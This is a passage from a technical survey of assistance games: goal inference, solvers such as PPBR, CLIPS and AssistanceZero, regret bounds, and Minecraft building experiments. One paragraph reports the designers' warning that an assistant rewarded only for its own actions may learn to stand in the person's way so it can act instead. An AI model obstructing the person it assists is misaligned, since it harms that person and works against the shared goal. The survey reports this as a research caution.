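The same experiments compared the game's optimal pair of policies with a literal pair, in which a literal robot runs IRL on a literal person. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

That comparison changes both the person and the robot, so Malik and colleagues also tested mixed pairs, using four recipes. Simulated people who followed the game's solution got the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over four kinds of robot. Literal people got it about 70% of the time if they were rational and 41% if they made Boltzmann mistakes. The robot's training mattered less. Robots trained for a teaching person averaged 77%, and a robot trained for a rational literal person averaged 76%. Only the robot trained for a literal person who makes mistakes did noticeably worse, at 66%.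 Most of the benefit therefore came from the person choosing informative actions.

Twelve volunteers then tried the task on a screen, once with each robot at each of four difficulty levels. Over all levels, the advantage of the robot that expected to be taught was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It was significant with five recipes and absent with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve preferred that robot. But the volunteers knew which robot expected to be taught, and many said they behaved in much the same way with both. Each person made only one attempt per condition, so the study is suggestive at most, and its designers call it very preliminary.

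### What still grows

The modified update removes the rules from the count of plans but leaves the branching. If there are N plans of a given length, the number that are one step longer is now

$$N' = |A^R| \cdot N^{|A^H|}$$

If the robot and the person each have four actions, there are 4 one-step plans, 1,024 two-step plans and about 4.4 trillion three-step plans before pruning. The old count had already passed a billion at two steps, so the saving is huge, but it extends the horizon by only a step or two, which isn't enough for a long task. The number of actions available to the person is an exponent in the count, which explains why adding an ingredient hurt the exact solver far more than adding a recipe.

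Adding recipes now increases computation mainly by lengthening each α-vector. Going from two recipes to six raised the exact solver's time only from 0.07 to 0.31 seconds. But each vector still needs an entry for every goal at every state, which becomes infeasible when the number of goals grows exponentially, as it does with feature weights.

Pineau and colleagues distinguish a "curse of dimensionality", which comes from the number of states, from a "curse of history", which comes from the number of possible sequences of actions and observations. Point-based methods address the curse of history but are still limited by the curse of dimensionality. Their own version handled problems with around a thousand states. They also note that robots can easily track a belief over a million states in real time, while computing exactly optimal behaviour seems infeasible beyond a few dozen.

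Guarantees for the approximate solvers are weak at realistic settings. Malik and colleagues prove that the error of adapted PBVI is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_B is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. At γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 400 times ε_B. To guarantee an error below 0.1 over all possible beliefs, the solver would need about 4,000 evenly spaced samples for two recipes, and many more for each recipe after that. In practice far fewer samples often do, but the theorem doesn't reveal when.

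### Adding what the person says

In all of these games, the person is not allowed to tell the robot what she wants, but *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) lets her speak. Its system, CLIPS, also lists every goal, but it does not solve the full game. It models the person as working out a joint plan for both parties, starting on her own part and sometimes mentioning a piece of the plan aloud. It assumes she expects the robot to follow the plan, so neither has to reason about what the other believes.

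CLIPS treats a sentence as evidence in the same way as an action. For each goal, it simulates the joint plan a few steps ahead and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as collecting a key. A random selection of up to three of these (four in a household task) forms a command c in a formal notation. A language model, given some example translations, then supplies the probability that a person would phrase that command as the sentence u that the robot heard. With one plan π_θ per goal, the update is

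$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\; P(a^H \mid s, \pi_\theta)\, \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid s, \pi_\theta)$$

The likelihoods of her movement and her sentence multiply. If the movement is twice as probable under one goal as under another, and the sentence is three times as probable, the odds shift by a factor of six. In one of the test problems, she asks for a red key when there are three. Her request doesn't specify which one, but her movements make one gem a more likely goal than the others, and only one of the keys helps her reach that gem.

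The robot must leave its own actions out of this update. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a robot that has been standing still could otherwise treat its own idleness as evidence and conclude that the human's goal requires no help.

Computing a plan for every goal in advance would be too slow, so CLIPS searches outward from the current state and reuses earlier value estimates to guide later searches. In the household task, this search was sometimes slow or unstable, so CLIPS instead uses a hand-written estimate that counts the items and movements remaining. CLIPS also keeps probabilities for 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, so it can learn how careful the person is instead of relying on a guess.

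To choose an action, the robot averages the remaining cost over its current belief and takes the action with the lowest average. This approximation, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. It takes little computation and often produces cautious behavior. In one problem, the robot could unlock either a door on the most efficient route to the most likely gem or a door that kept two likely gems within reach, and it chose the second. A robot that drew one goal at random from its belief and pursued it opened the first, riskier door 66% of the time. But a QMDP robot assigns no value to gathering information, so it never asks a question.

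### How many observations a sentence replaces

The tests used 30 problems set in a grid with locked doors, keys and four gems, and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator with six to twelve goals. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS.

| Evidence used | Gems: true goal | Gems: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
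|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and language (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

A hundred people also judged the gem problems, and on average they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67. Their guesses about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with those of CLIPS. GPT-4V, a vision model from 2023, scored 0.29 because it misread the positions of keys and doors. Its result is poor evidence about current models.

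In these runs, the robot stopped updating its belief once the instruction arrived. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested robots that kept watching and updating, and that comparison is the best guide to how much language shortens the plans. With continued updating, the plans of the robot that saw only actions were 15% longer than those of CLIPS in the gem problems, down from 68%, and 3% longer in the household problems. Continued updating changed the length of the CLIPS plans by only 1% in the gem problems. In the household problems, it made them 12% longer on average, largely because in one case the robot and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other.

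A robot that only watches a person can eventually learn much of what her instructions would have told it, but only after it could already have been helping, because a single sentence can mention several actions she hasn't taken yet. The amount of time saved depends on the problems, which the designers wrote to include ambiguous and incomplete instructions. A simulated person carried out the plans, so the results don't show how much time a real user would save.

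### Signs that the problem is too big

A solution that changes from run to run is one warning sign. Malik and colleagues kept their human study to two steps because they could solve longer tasks only with POMCP, and couldn't be sure that separate runs would give the robot equally good behaviour. To check for this, a designer can plan the same task several times, then repeat with ten times as many samples. If the values still differ or keep rising, the planner hasn't solved the game. A value stuck at zero, like standard PBVI's with five ingredients, may only mean that no simulation reached a reward.

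Response time is another limit. CLIPS allows ten seconds for updating plans in the gem problems. If each goal needed that long and the updates ran one after another, a hundred goals could take over a quarter of an hour per step. The number of possible commands also grows quickly. Before any pruning, 20 actions worth mentioning yield 1,350 commands of up to three actions and 6,195 of up to four. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that listing everything becomes impractical as goals, plans and commands increase, and they suggest sampling the likely ones instead.

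Sometimes the list can't be completed, because users will want dishes that nobody thought to include. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose and score candidate goals as the person cooks and talks. Their robot asks a question when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum for that number of candidates, exceeds the current penalty for interrupting. They report fewer mistakes than methods using only language or only actions, in simulated and small real-world cooking tests. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) also maintains a changing set of goals, drawn from conversation and written in ordinary language. The optimality theorem no longer holds for either approach, and a goal that the language model never proposes gets no probability,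 whatever the person does.

A missing goal is easy to overlook because the robot's probabilities always add up to one, so as evidence accumulates, the robot can become nearly certain of the listed goal that fits best, even if it fits poorly. The designer can check for this by recording how probable each of the person's actions was before the probabilities were rescaled. If she has four possible actions and even the best-fitting goal keeps giving her actual choices less than a one-in-four chance, the model predicts her worse than random guessing, and either the list or the model of her behaviour is wrong.

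## Faster methods for special kinds of game

Exact solvers work on any assistance game with a short list of goals, but even with the modified Bellman update of Malik and colleagues, they rarely get beyond a few steps. Two papers from July 2026 get further by covering fewer games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, covers tasks in which the person's next action can reveal her goal without any loss to her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Mark Bedaywi and colleagues, covers one-step tasks that the same person and assistant repeat many times. The guarantees are useful only if a task meets the conditions, most of which a designer can check on paper.

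### Solving for her choices and the robot's reading together

Lazarski and Fisac build on Fisac and colleagues' 2017 pragmatic-pedagogic solution, in which how the human chooses actions and how the robot interprets them must agree. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step to find this agreement. At each step, they look for action values and a belief update that are consistent with each other for every state and belief.

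In the test task, a person makes soup or salad in a kitchen with a robot's help. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never works out what she wants.

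With four recipes and no initial preference among them, the simulated pairs made the right dish this often:

| Simulated person | Literal pair | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the person is careless. These simulated people also behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, which real people won't.

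The method still takes a lot of computation, because it needs values for every belief as well as every state. For a two-recipe example, Fisac and colleagues divided the beliefs into a grid. With steps of 10%, a grid has 286 possible beliefs for each state when there are four recipes, and 92,378 when there are ten. They acknowledge that their method leaves a problem much like a POMDP, which is intractable in general.

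### Planning as if the goal will soon be known

A much cheaper option is QMDP, the approximation that CLIPS used in the previous section. It comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The robot first solves the task separately for each goal, as if it knew that goal, and then averages the results using its current belief:

$$Q(s, b, a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s, a; \theta)$$

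This method assumes the uncertainty will vanish after one step, so the robot never asks questions. Sutton and Barto note that the method often works surprisingly well anyway.

Suppose a robot thinks a woman is equally likely to want tea or coffee. It can serve only once and earns 1 for the right drink. Serving now has an expected reward of 0.5. With a discount of 0.95, waiting one step scores 0.95, because QMDP is based on the assumption that the robot will know the answer by then. Asking her scores 0.95 minus the penalty for interrupting her, so the robot waits. If she does nothing to reveal which drink she wants, it will wait again at the next step and could wait forever.

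Lazarski and Fisac looked for games in which the assumption behind QMDP is true because the person's next action really does settle the matter.

### A limit on what a literal robot can infer

In one example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The finished shape is either wide, with both remaining blocks beside the stack, or tall, with one beside it and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot sees where it went and places the last one. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores -1.

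Suppose she wants the wide shape and the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block beside the stack, the only move that helps. Someone who wanted the tall shape could start in either place, so a literal robot expects that person to choose "beside" half the time. The likelihoods are 1 and ½, and the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape.

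Starting on top wouldn't help her either, because the literal robot would then rule out the wide shape. No action gets her the shape she wants. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

Lazarski and Fisac prove a general version of this ceiling. Suppose that k actions are best for her true goal θ*, and that all of them are also among the m best actions for another goal θ′. If she takes one of the k, a literal robot's belief in her true goal can't exceed

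$$b^{+}(\theta^\star) = \frac{m\, b(\theta^\star)}{m\, b(\theta^\star) + k\, b(\theta')}$$

In the block task, k is 1 and m is 2, so the limit is 2b/(1 + b), where b is the prior. The limit is below one half when b is below one third.

The ceiling applies to a single action. If she could keep making choices like this one, each would double the odds of the wide shape, and a literal robot that initially gave that shape a probability of 0.2 would give it more than one half after the third choice. The ceiling matters most when the robot has to commit early or can't undo a mistake.

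### Four levels of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fisac's method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR), has the robot reason through four levels. The robot only imagines the first three and acts at the fourth.

| Level | Assumption | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| H0, person | she is working alone | takes the best action for her goal |
| R1, robot | the person is H0 | updates its belief, then usually picks the best reply |
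| H2, person | the robot is R1 | takes the action that turns out best after R1's reply |
| R3, robot | the person is H2 | updates its belief, then picks the best reply |

R1 is noisy. Its constant β^R works like the person's β. With β^R = 1, the value that Lazarski and Fisac use in two of their three plots, and a prior of 0.2, the two actions look like this to H2:

| Her block | R1 replies "beside" | R1 replies "on top" | Value if she wants wide | Value if she wants tall |
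|---|---|---|---|---|
| beside | 34% | 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| on top | 88% | 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now does better by starting on top, because R1 is then more likely to reply correctly. Only someone who wants the wide shape should start beside the stack, so R3 takes that move as evidence that she wants the wide shape. As her assumed rationality grows, R3's belief in the wide shape tends to 1, and it places the last block correctly.

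Lazarski and Fisac call this robot corrigible, meaning that the human can redirect it with one action, whatever it believed beforehand. AI safety researchers often use the word more broadly, for a system that accepts correction or shutdown.

### When one round is enough

The method is exactly optimal if the game is "action-separable" at the current state and belief. This means that H2's best actions for one goal must not overlap with her best actions for any other. Signalling her goal must also lose no reward, so that after any of these actions the pair can still earn the oracle value, the most they could earn if the robot had known her goal from the start.

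This holds because her action reveals the goal, so R3 can act from then on as if it had always known it. Signaling the goal doesn't reduce the pair's reward, so they achieve the oracle value. No pair of policies can exceed that value, so further levels of reasoning can't improve on it.

PPBR checks both conditions as it runs:

1. Work out how H0 would act for each goal.
2. For each of her actions, compute R1's belief and the probability of each reply.
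3. For each goal, find the action or actions with the highest value for H2.
4. Stop if two goals share one of these actions.
5. Stop if any of these actions puts the oracle value out of reach.

If the procedure reaches the end, the robot has a table that links each signalling action to one goal. The running time is O(|Θ||Aᴴ||Aᴿ|). With ten goals and 20 actions for each player, there are about 4,000 combinations, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint actions for the coordinator in the general reduction. This excludes the work of finding the oracle values. In the block example those are the immediate rewards, but in a longer task the designer has to solve an ordinary planning problem for every goal.

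A designer can often rule a task out without running anything, because a single action can't distinguish more goals than the person has actions.

| Task | Goals | Her actions | Separate signals? | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two blocks | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Office supplies, θ is 0.1 or 0.49 | 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| Cooking with ten recipes | 10 | 4 | impossible | – |
| Minecraft house | about 10⁴⁰⁰ | more than 20,000 | impossible | – |

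The office game narrowly fails the check. A person with θ = 0.49 signals by making one paperclip and one staple, and the pair earns 51.00. If the robot had already known θ, she could have made two staples and the pair would have earned 51.02. PPBR rejects this game, although its policies would lose less than 0.1% of the reward. A failed check therefore removes the guarantee of optimality but doesn't mean the method would do badly.

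Whether a game is separable also depends on when the designer checks. At the start of the block task, the human can only put down a first block, which reveals nothing, so the game becomes separable only later. In a larger task, a slower planner could handle the opening and PPBR could take over once few goals remain. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work multi-step versions and actions that narrow down the goals without settling on one.

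### People who make mistakes or don't teach

The optimality theorem assumes a perfectly rational person. With a prior of 0.2 and β^R = 1, after R3 sees a block beside the stack, its belief in the wide shape is 95% if it assumes β = 10 and 71% if it assumes β = 5. If it assumes a β below about 2.7, it still builds the tall shape.

The choice of β^R matters even more, because making the imaginary R1 more competent can make the real robot worse. If R1 never made mistakes, it would answer "beside" with "on top" and "on top" with "beside", so it would build the tall shape either way. H2 would then have no reason to prefer either action, and the signal would vanish. At this prior, the inference depends entirely on R1's occasional errors. With β^R = 10, those errors are so rare that R3 would have to assume a β of about 545, instead of 2.7, before it built the wide shape.

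Some people are literal, meaning they don't teach the robot. Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of robot-person pairs for every game with a shared reward. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person, a literal robot with a pedagogic person, a literal robot with a literal person, and a pragmatic robot with a literal person. Each step in the ranking follows from a definition. For example, the literal robot is defined as the best response to a literal person, so no other robot can do better with her.

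In the block task, if 20% of people want the wide shape and nobody makes mistakes, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is what 80% of people want. The pragmatic robot fails whenever a literal person who wants the tall shape starts beside the stack. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape teach. If 5% of people want the wide shape, that threshold rises to about 89%. When the prior is above one third, the two robots act identically.

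Lazarski and Fisac respond to this concern by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. That is true here, because a user who got the wrong shape could change her first move next time, while with the literal robot no move would produce the wide shape. But she would have to discover the convention herself, and in Milli and Dragan's data the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach.

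The evidence for PPBR so far comes from calculations on the two-goal block task, with no human participants. Lazarski (2026) also tested the approach on a building task in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis from April.

### Learning a code over many rounds

PPBR requires actions that already mean something. In the earlier example, either the blue or the red button could stand for either object. Neither button is worth anything to someone working alone, so R1 learns nothing from a press, H2 is indifferent between the buttons, and the check fails. A person and an assistant could still settle on a code by trial and error, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how well they can do this.

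In their game, each round begins with a new θ that only the person sees. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Only what they have learned carries over to the next round.

The number of possible conventions is large even for a small game. Her policy assigns an action to each goal, and the assistant's policy assigns a reply to each of her actions. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ = 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁰.

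Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance by "assistance regret", which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

Here T is the number of rounds and α is the fraction of the best total that the pair aims for, set at 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If the best fixed pair would have earned 8,000, the target is about 5,057, and a pair that earned 5,000 has a regret of 57. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round from the 63% target shrinks towards zero, but the shortfall from the best total may not.

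### Diminishing returns

Once the assistant's replies are fixed, the human's best policy is easy to find. For each goal, she picks the action whose reply gives the highest reward. The search therefore needs to cover only the assistant's policies. With five actions each, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 of these, which is manageable, but with 20 actions each there are about 10²⁶.

To avoid checking them all, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat each assistant policy as a set of action-reply pairs, such as "one knock, fetch the ladder", with at most one reply for each action. The value of a set for a given goal is the reward of its best pair. This value has diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that adding a pair to a set never increases the value more than adding it to a subset would.

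Suppose the toolbox and the ladder each satisfy five of ten equally likely goals, with two goals in common. Adding the ladder to an empty set gains five goals, but adding it after the toolbox gains only three.

Efficient algorithms can get within a known factor of the best such set. The algorithm used here first allows fractional policies, in which a knock can mean "ladder" to degree 0.2, because standard learning methods handle those well. It then rounds the fractions at random to get a real policy. Suppose five different actions each have a fifth of their weight on a reply that satisfies a goal. Under the fractional policy, that goal counts as fully satisfied. After independent rounding, at least one of the five replies is present with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. As the weight is split among more actions, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, the source of the 63% figure.

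### Two learners at once

The person and the assistant can't run this algorithm together, because only she sees θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have her run it alone and follow her half of the policy it produces. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each of her actions, and each one learns from the rewards which reply to that action is best.

Whenever her policy changes, some of what the assistant has learned becomes wrong, so her algorithm must switch policies rarely and the assistant's must adapt quickly when it does. If both conditions hold, regret grows as about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two also agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to about T^(1/2), and no algorithm can achieve a lower power of T.

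Cutting the average shortfall tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate, compared with 100 times as many at the faster one. The bound also grows with the number of actions. With five actions each, its leading term is 25 × T^(3/4), leaving out logarithms and an unknown constant. Someone who makes 20 requests a day makes 7,300 in a year, after which the term is about 2.7 per round, but the most anyone can earn in a round is 1. Unless the constant is small, the bound guarantees nothing after a year of use. Actual performance might be much better, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

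The faster rate is demanding for the person. When her policy switches, she first plays a secret random string of actions to alert the assistant, then spells out the assistant's new policy action by action. If they have five actions each and play 10,000 rounds, the string takes 12 rounds and the policy takes another five. During those 17 rounds, the code determines her actions, regardless of what she wants at the time.

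### Why 63% is the limit

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can beat 1 − 1/e in general unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists expect.

The proof uses games in which her action is purely a signal. Suppose she has three buttons, the assistant can fetch any one of 20 toolkits, and each round she needs one particular tool. The best code assigns the buttons to the three kits that together contain the most tools. Choosing those kits is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. If an efficient learner had low regret against a higher target, running it on randomly chosen tools would eventually produce a code whose kits exceed that fraction.

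This is a worst-case result about large games, and it need not apply to small ones. If a designer knows the rewards and how often each goal comes up, a computer can find the best code for ten goals and five actions by trying all 3,125 assistant policies, which takes about 156,000 reward look-ups. The 63% limit starts to matter when there are too many policies to try.

### What the learning guarantee requires

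The hardest condition to meet is that the person follows the prescribed algorithm. She has to know what every combination of actions would have earned in each round, update a fractional policy, and round it at random, which no ordinary user will do. The theorem is easier to apply when a program takes her place, as in a game between two software agents.

The assistant's half is more realistic, since it needs to know only its own actions and the reward it receives. But it has to see that reward after every round, whereas the robots in earlier sections learned from the person's behaviour alone. In a home, the person would probably have to rate every reply.

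Finally, her goals must not depend on what has happened in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can go wrong if they do. Suppose she has five signals for six goals, and an adversary who knows the history always picks a goal the pair is unlikely to communicate. However long they play, the pair then succeeds in at most half the rounds on average, while the best fixed code would have succeeded in at least five sixths of them.

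Real people's goals depend on what a robot has just done, even though people aren't adversaries. Someone who has received a coffee is less likely to want another, and someone whose robot has dropped a cup now wants the floor swept. The theorem doesn't cover a task if the next goal depends on the robot's last reply, which a designer can check in a log of past requests.

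## Training an assistant when the goals are too many to list

The solvers described so far either store a number for every goal or look for one action that singles a goal out. Neither approach can handle Minecraft houses, because there are more possible houses than a computer could store. AssistanceZero, an algorithm by Laidlaw and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict the house from what has happened so far and plans with those predictions, so it doesn't need to list every house. Nobody has proved that the resulting assistant is close to optimal, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

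### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simplified version of Minecraft for this purpose. The person and the assistant share an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of 1,100 cells, with ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block or break one. There are 11,000 possible actions for placing blocks (1,100 cells times ten types) and 1,100 for breaking them. The reported total of over 20,000 seems to include another 11,000 for handing blocks to the other player, which matters only in a version with limited supplies. The experiments used unlimited supplies, which makes helping harder because the assistant can't be useful just by fetching materials.

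The reward parameters θ specify the finished house cell by cell. The houses come from an earlier project, CraftAssist, which asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank many of the larger ones to fit. They trained on one set of houses and tested on another. An assistant that kept a belief over only the training houses would fail the test because it would give every test house zero probability.

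The reward is based on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current grid s into the house. Both players earn the amount by which the distance falls:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here s′ is the grid after both have acted. (The paper's formula reverses the two terms, which would reward the players for tearing the house down.) Placing a correct block or breaking a wrong one earns +1, and doing the opposite earns −1. One appendix gives 0 instead of −1 for placing a block of the wrong type in a cell that the house fills, but the folder names in the released code package, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, contain "place_wrong_reward_-1", which agrees with the main text.

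Without a discount, the rewards in an episode would add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. The total would then be the same for every finished house, whoever built it and however long it took. The discount of 0.95 makes speed matter: a correct block counts as 1 if placed now and 0.36 if placed 20 steps later.

The person in these experiments is a program, built by Laidlaw and colleagues, that sees the house and imitates recorded players (see the next section). The program's policy stays fixed during training, so the assistant faces a POMDP. Working alone, the simulated person completes 71% of an average test house with 200 place and break actions.

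### Why ordinary reinforcement learning learns to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Such methods run many episodes and make an action more likely if the rewards after it were higher than expected. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. The assistant trained with PPO had no trouble building houses when it could see the plan, but it built 0.0% of the average house when the plan was hidden.

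The reward explains much of this. If the assistant places a block that is correct with probability p, it earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

An untrained assistant that is right one time in ten loses an average of 0.8 per block it places, but loses nothing if it does nothing, so PPO soon trains it to build less often. But PPO learns which blocks are correct only from the rewards that follow the assistant's actions, so an assistant that has stopped building no longer gets the experience that would raise p above one half.

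Noise makes the problem worse. When p is 0.6, a block earns 0.2 on average, but each result is either +1 or −1. It would take about 100 blocks to distinguish the average from zero with reasonable confidence, even if nothing else affected the reward. In the game, the person's rewards are mixed in as well.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several fixes. Each row of the table except the last adds one change to the row above it. The figures are averages over 1,000 episodes with test houses.

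| Version of PPO | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| No memory in the network | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |

The memory was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one step to the next. Removing it helped, which is odd because the assistant needs to know what the person has done. Part of the reason may be that the network's input includes who last changed each cell, so much of the history is visible in the current grid.

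The second repair removes the noise from the person's rewards, but it also changes the assistant's objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant trained this way could be dangerous, because it may have an incentive to keep the person from acting so that it can act instead. If she is about to finish a wall, the assistant loses no reward by standing in her way, and it has more blocks left to place. Under the shared reward, the delay would reduce the reward for both of them.

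The third repair deals with blocks of the wrong type. When the assistant places a block where the house has one, an additional loss adjusts the network towards the correct type. This loss fades out over the first two million training steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried to improve PPO by training its network to predict the whole house, much as AssistanceZero's network does. Adding this training to the best variant reduced the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Evidently, sharing layers between the two outputs isn't enough for a network to learn to act on its predictions.

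Small differences between the PPO variants are weak evidence that one is better than another, though, because an appendix reports 0.0% for what looks like the same configuration that scored 3.5% in the main results.

### Four outputs from one network

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network assigns probabilities to moves and estimates how good a position is. The search uses these outputs to look ahead, and the network then learns to match the search's choices.

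To look ahead, AlphaZero needs the next state and reward for each move. In an assistance game, the assistant has neither in advance, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on θ. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore added two output heads to AlphaZero's usual two. All four heads take the history h as input, which is everything that has happened in the episode so far.

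| Head | Output |
|---|---|
| Policy | a probability for each of the assistant's actions |
| Value | one number, the discounted reward still to come |
| Reward parameters | for each cell, a probability for each of the ten block types |
| Person's action | a probability for each thing the person might do next |

The heads share a network that processes the grid in three dimensions. It has six convolutional blocks, which combine information from neighbouring cells, and two LSTM blocks, which give every cell its own memory.

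The two new heads are trained by supervised learning. During training, the simulator has the true house and records what the person did, so every step provides a correct answer for both heads. The assistant's predictions can therefore improve even while it does nothing, and once p passes one half for some cell, the search calculates that placing the block has a positive expected reward. Because the assistant doesn't have to discover this by trial and error, AssistanceZero avoids PPO's problem of getting stuck doing nothing.

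### The search, step by step

During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each action. One simulation goes as follows:

1. Start from the current history and choose the assistant action with the highest score, using the formula below.
2. Draw an action for the person from the probabilities that the network predicts.
3. Apply both actions to the grid, whose rules are known, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
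4. Continue from the new history in the same way until the simulation reaches one that the search has not visited before. Run the network on it.
5. Add up the discounted rewards along the path and the network's estimate of what comes after, and update the average value of every action on the path.

The score in the first step is

$$Q(h, a^R) + c\, \pi(a^R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$

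Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is the number of times the search has tried the action, π is the policy head's probability for it, and c, which is 1 here, sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has tried "place stone" four times with an average of 0.6 and "move left" 15 times with an average of 0.5, and the policy head gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. They score 0.69 and 0.58. An untried action with a probability of 0.05 takes the average of all values so far, 0.52, as its starting Q and scores 0.74, so the search tries it next.

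After the last simulation, the assistant picks an action with probability proportional to its number of visits raised to the power 1.5, which favours the most visited actions. Since thousands of the actions differ only in location and block type, the search first chooses the kind of action and then its details.

Step 3 uses different beliefs to value the person's and the assistant's actions. If the person places a stone block, that is evidence that the house has stone there, so the search values her action using the belief updated after it. The assistant doesn't know θ, so its action reveals nothing about the house. The search can therefore value that action using the belief from before the person moved, which keeps the randomness of her simulated action out of the estimate.

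Because the network recalculates its belief after every simulated action, the search can identify when waiting is better than acting. Suppose a block is correct with probability 0.5, and the person's next action will change that probability to either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. Placing the block now is worth 0 on average. Waiting one step and placing it only if the probability rises is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.38. QMDP would overvalue the same wait at 0.475. AssistanceZero can estimate the value of waiting roughly correctly, as long as its predictions are accurate.

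### What a cell-by-cell belief keeps and loses

A belief over whole houses would need about 10⁴⁰⁰ numbers. The reward-parameter head produces 11,000, ten for each cell. It predicts which block is likely in each cell as though the cells were independent, so it doesn't describe which whole houses are likely.

If an assistant knows that exactly one of three cells in a wall is the doorway, but not which one, each cell should hold a block with probability 2/3. Filling in a cell earns 1/3 on average, so filling all three earns 1, which is correct because two blocks will be right and one wrong. But treating the cells as independent loses the fact that the wall has a door. It gives a probability of 8/27, or about 30%, that all three cells are solid, when the true probability is zero.

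Losing the correlations between cells does not affect the expected immediate reward in this game, because the edit distance is a sum over cells and the expected reward for one block depends only on the probabilities for that cell. A different reward could depend on the correlations. For example, if there were a large penalty for a house that nobody can enter, an assistant that treated the cells as independent would underestimate the risk of walling up the door.

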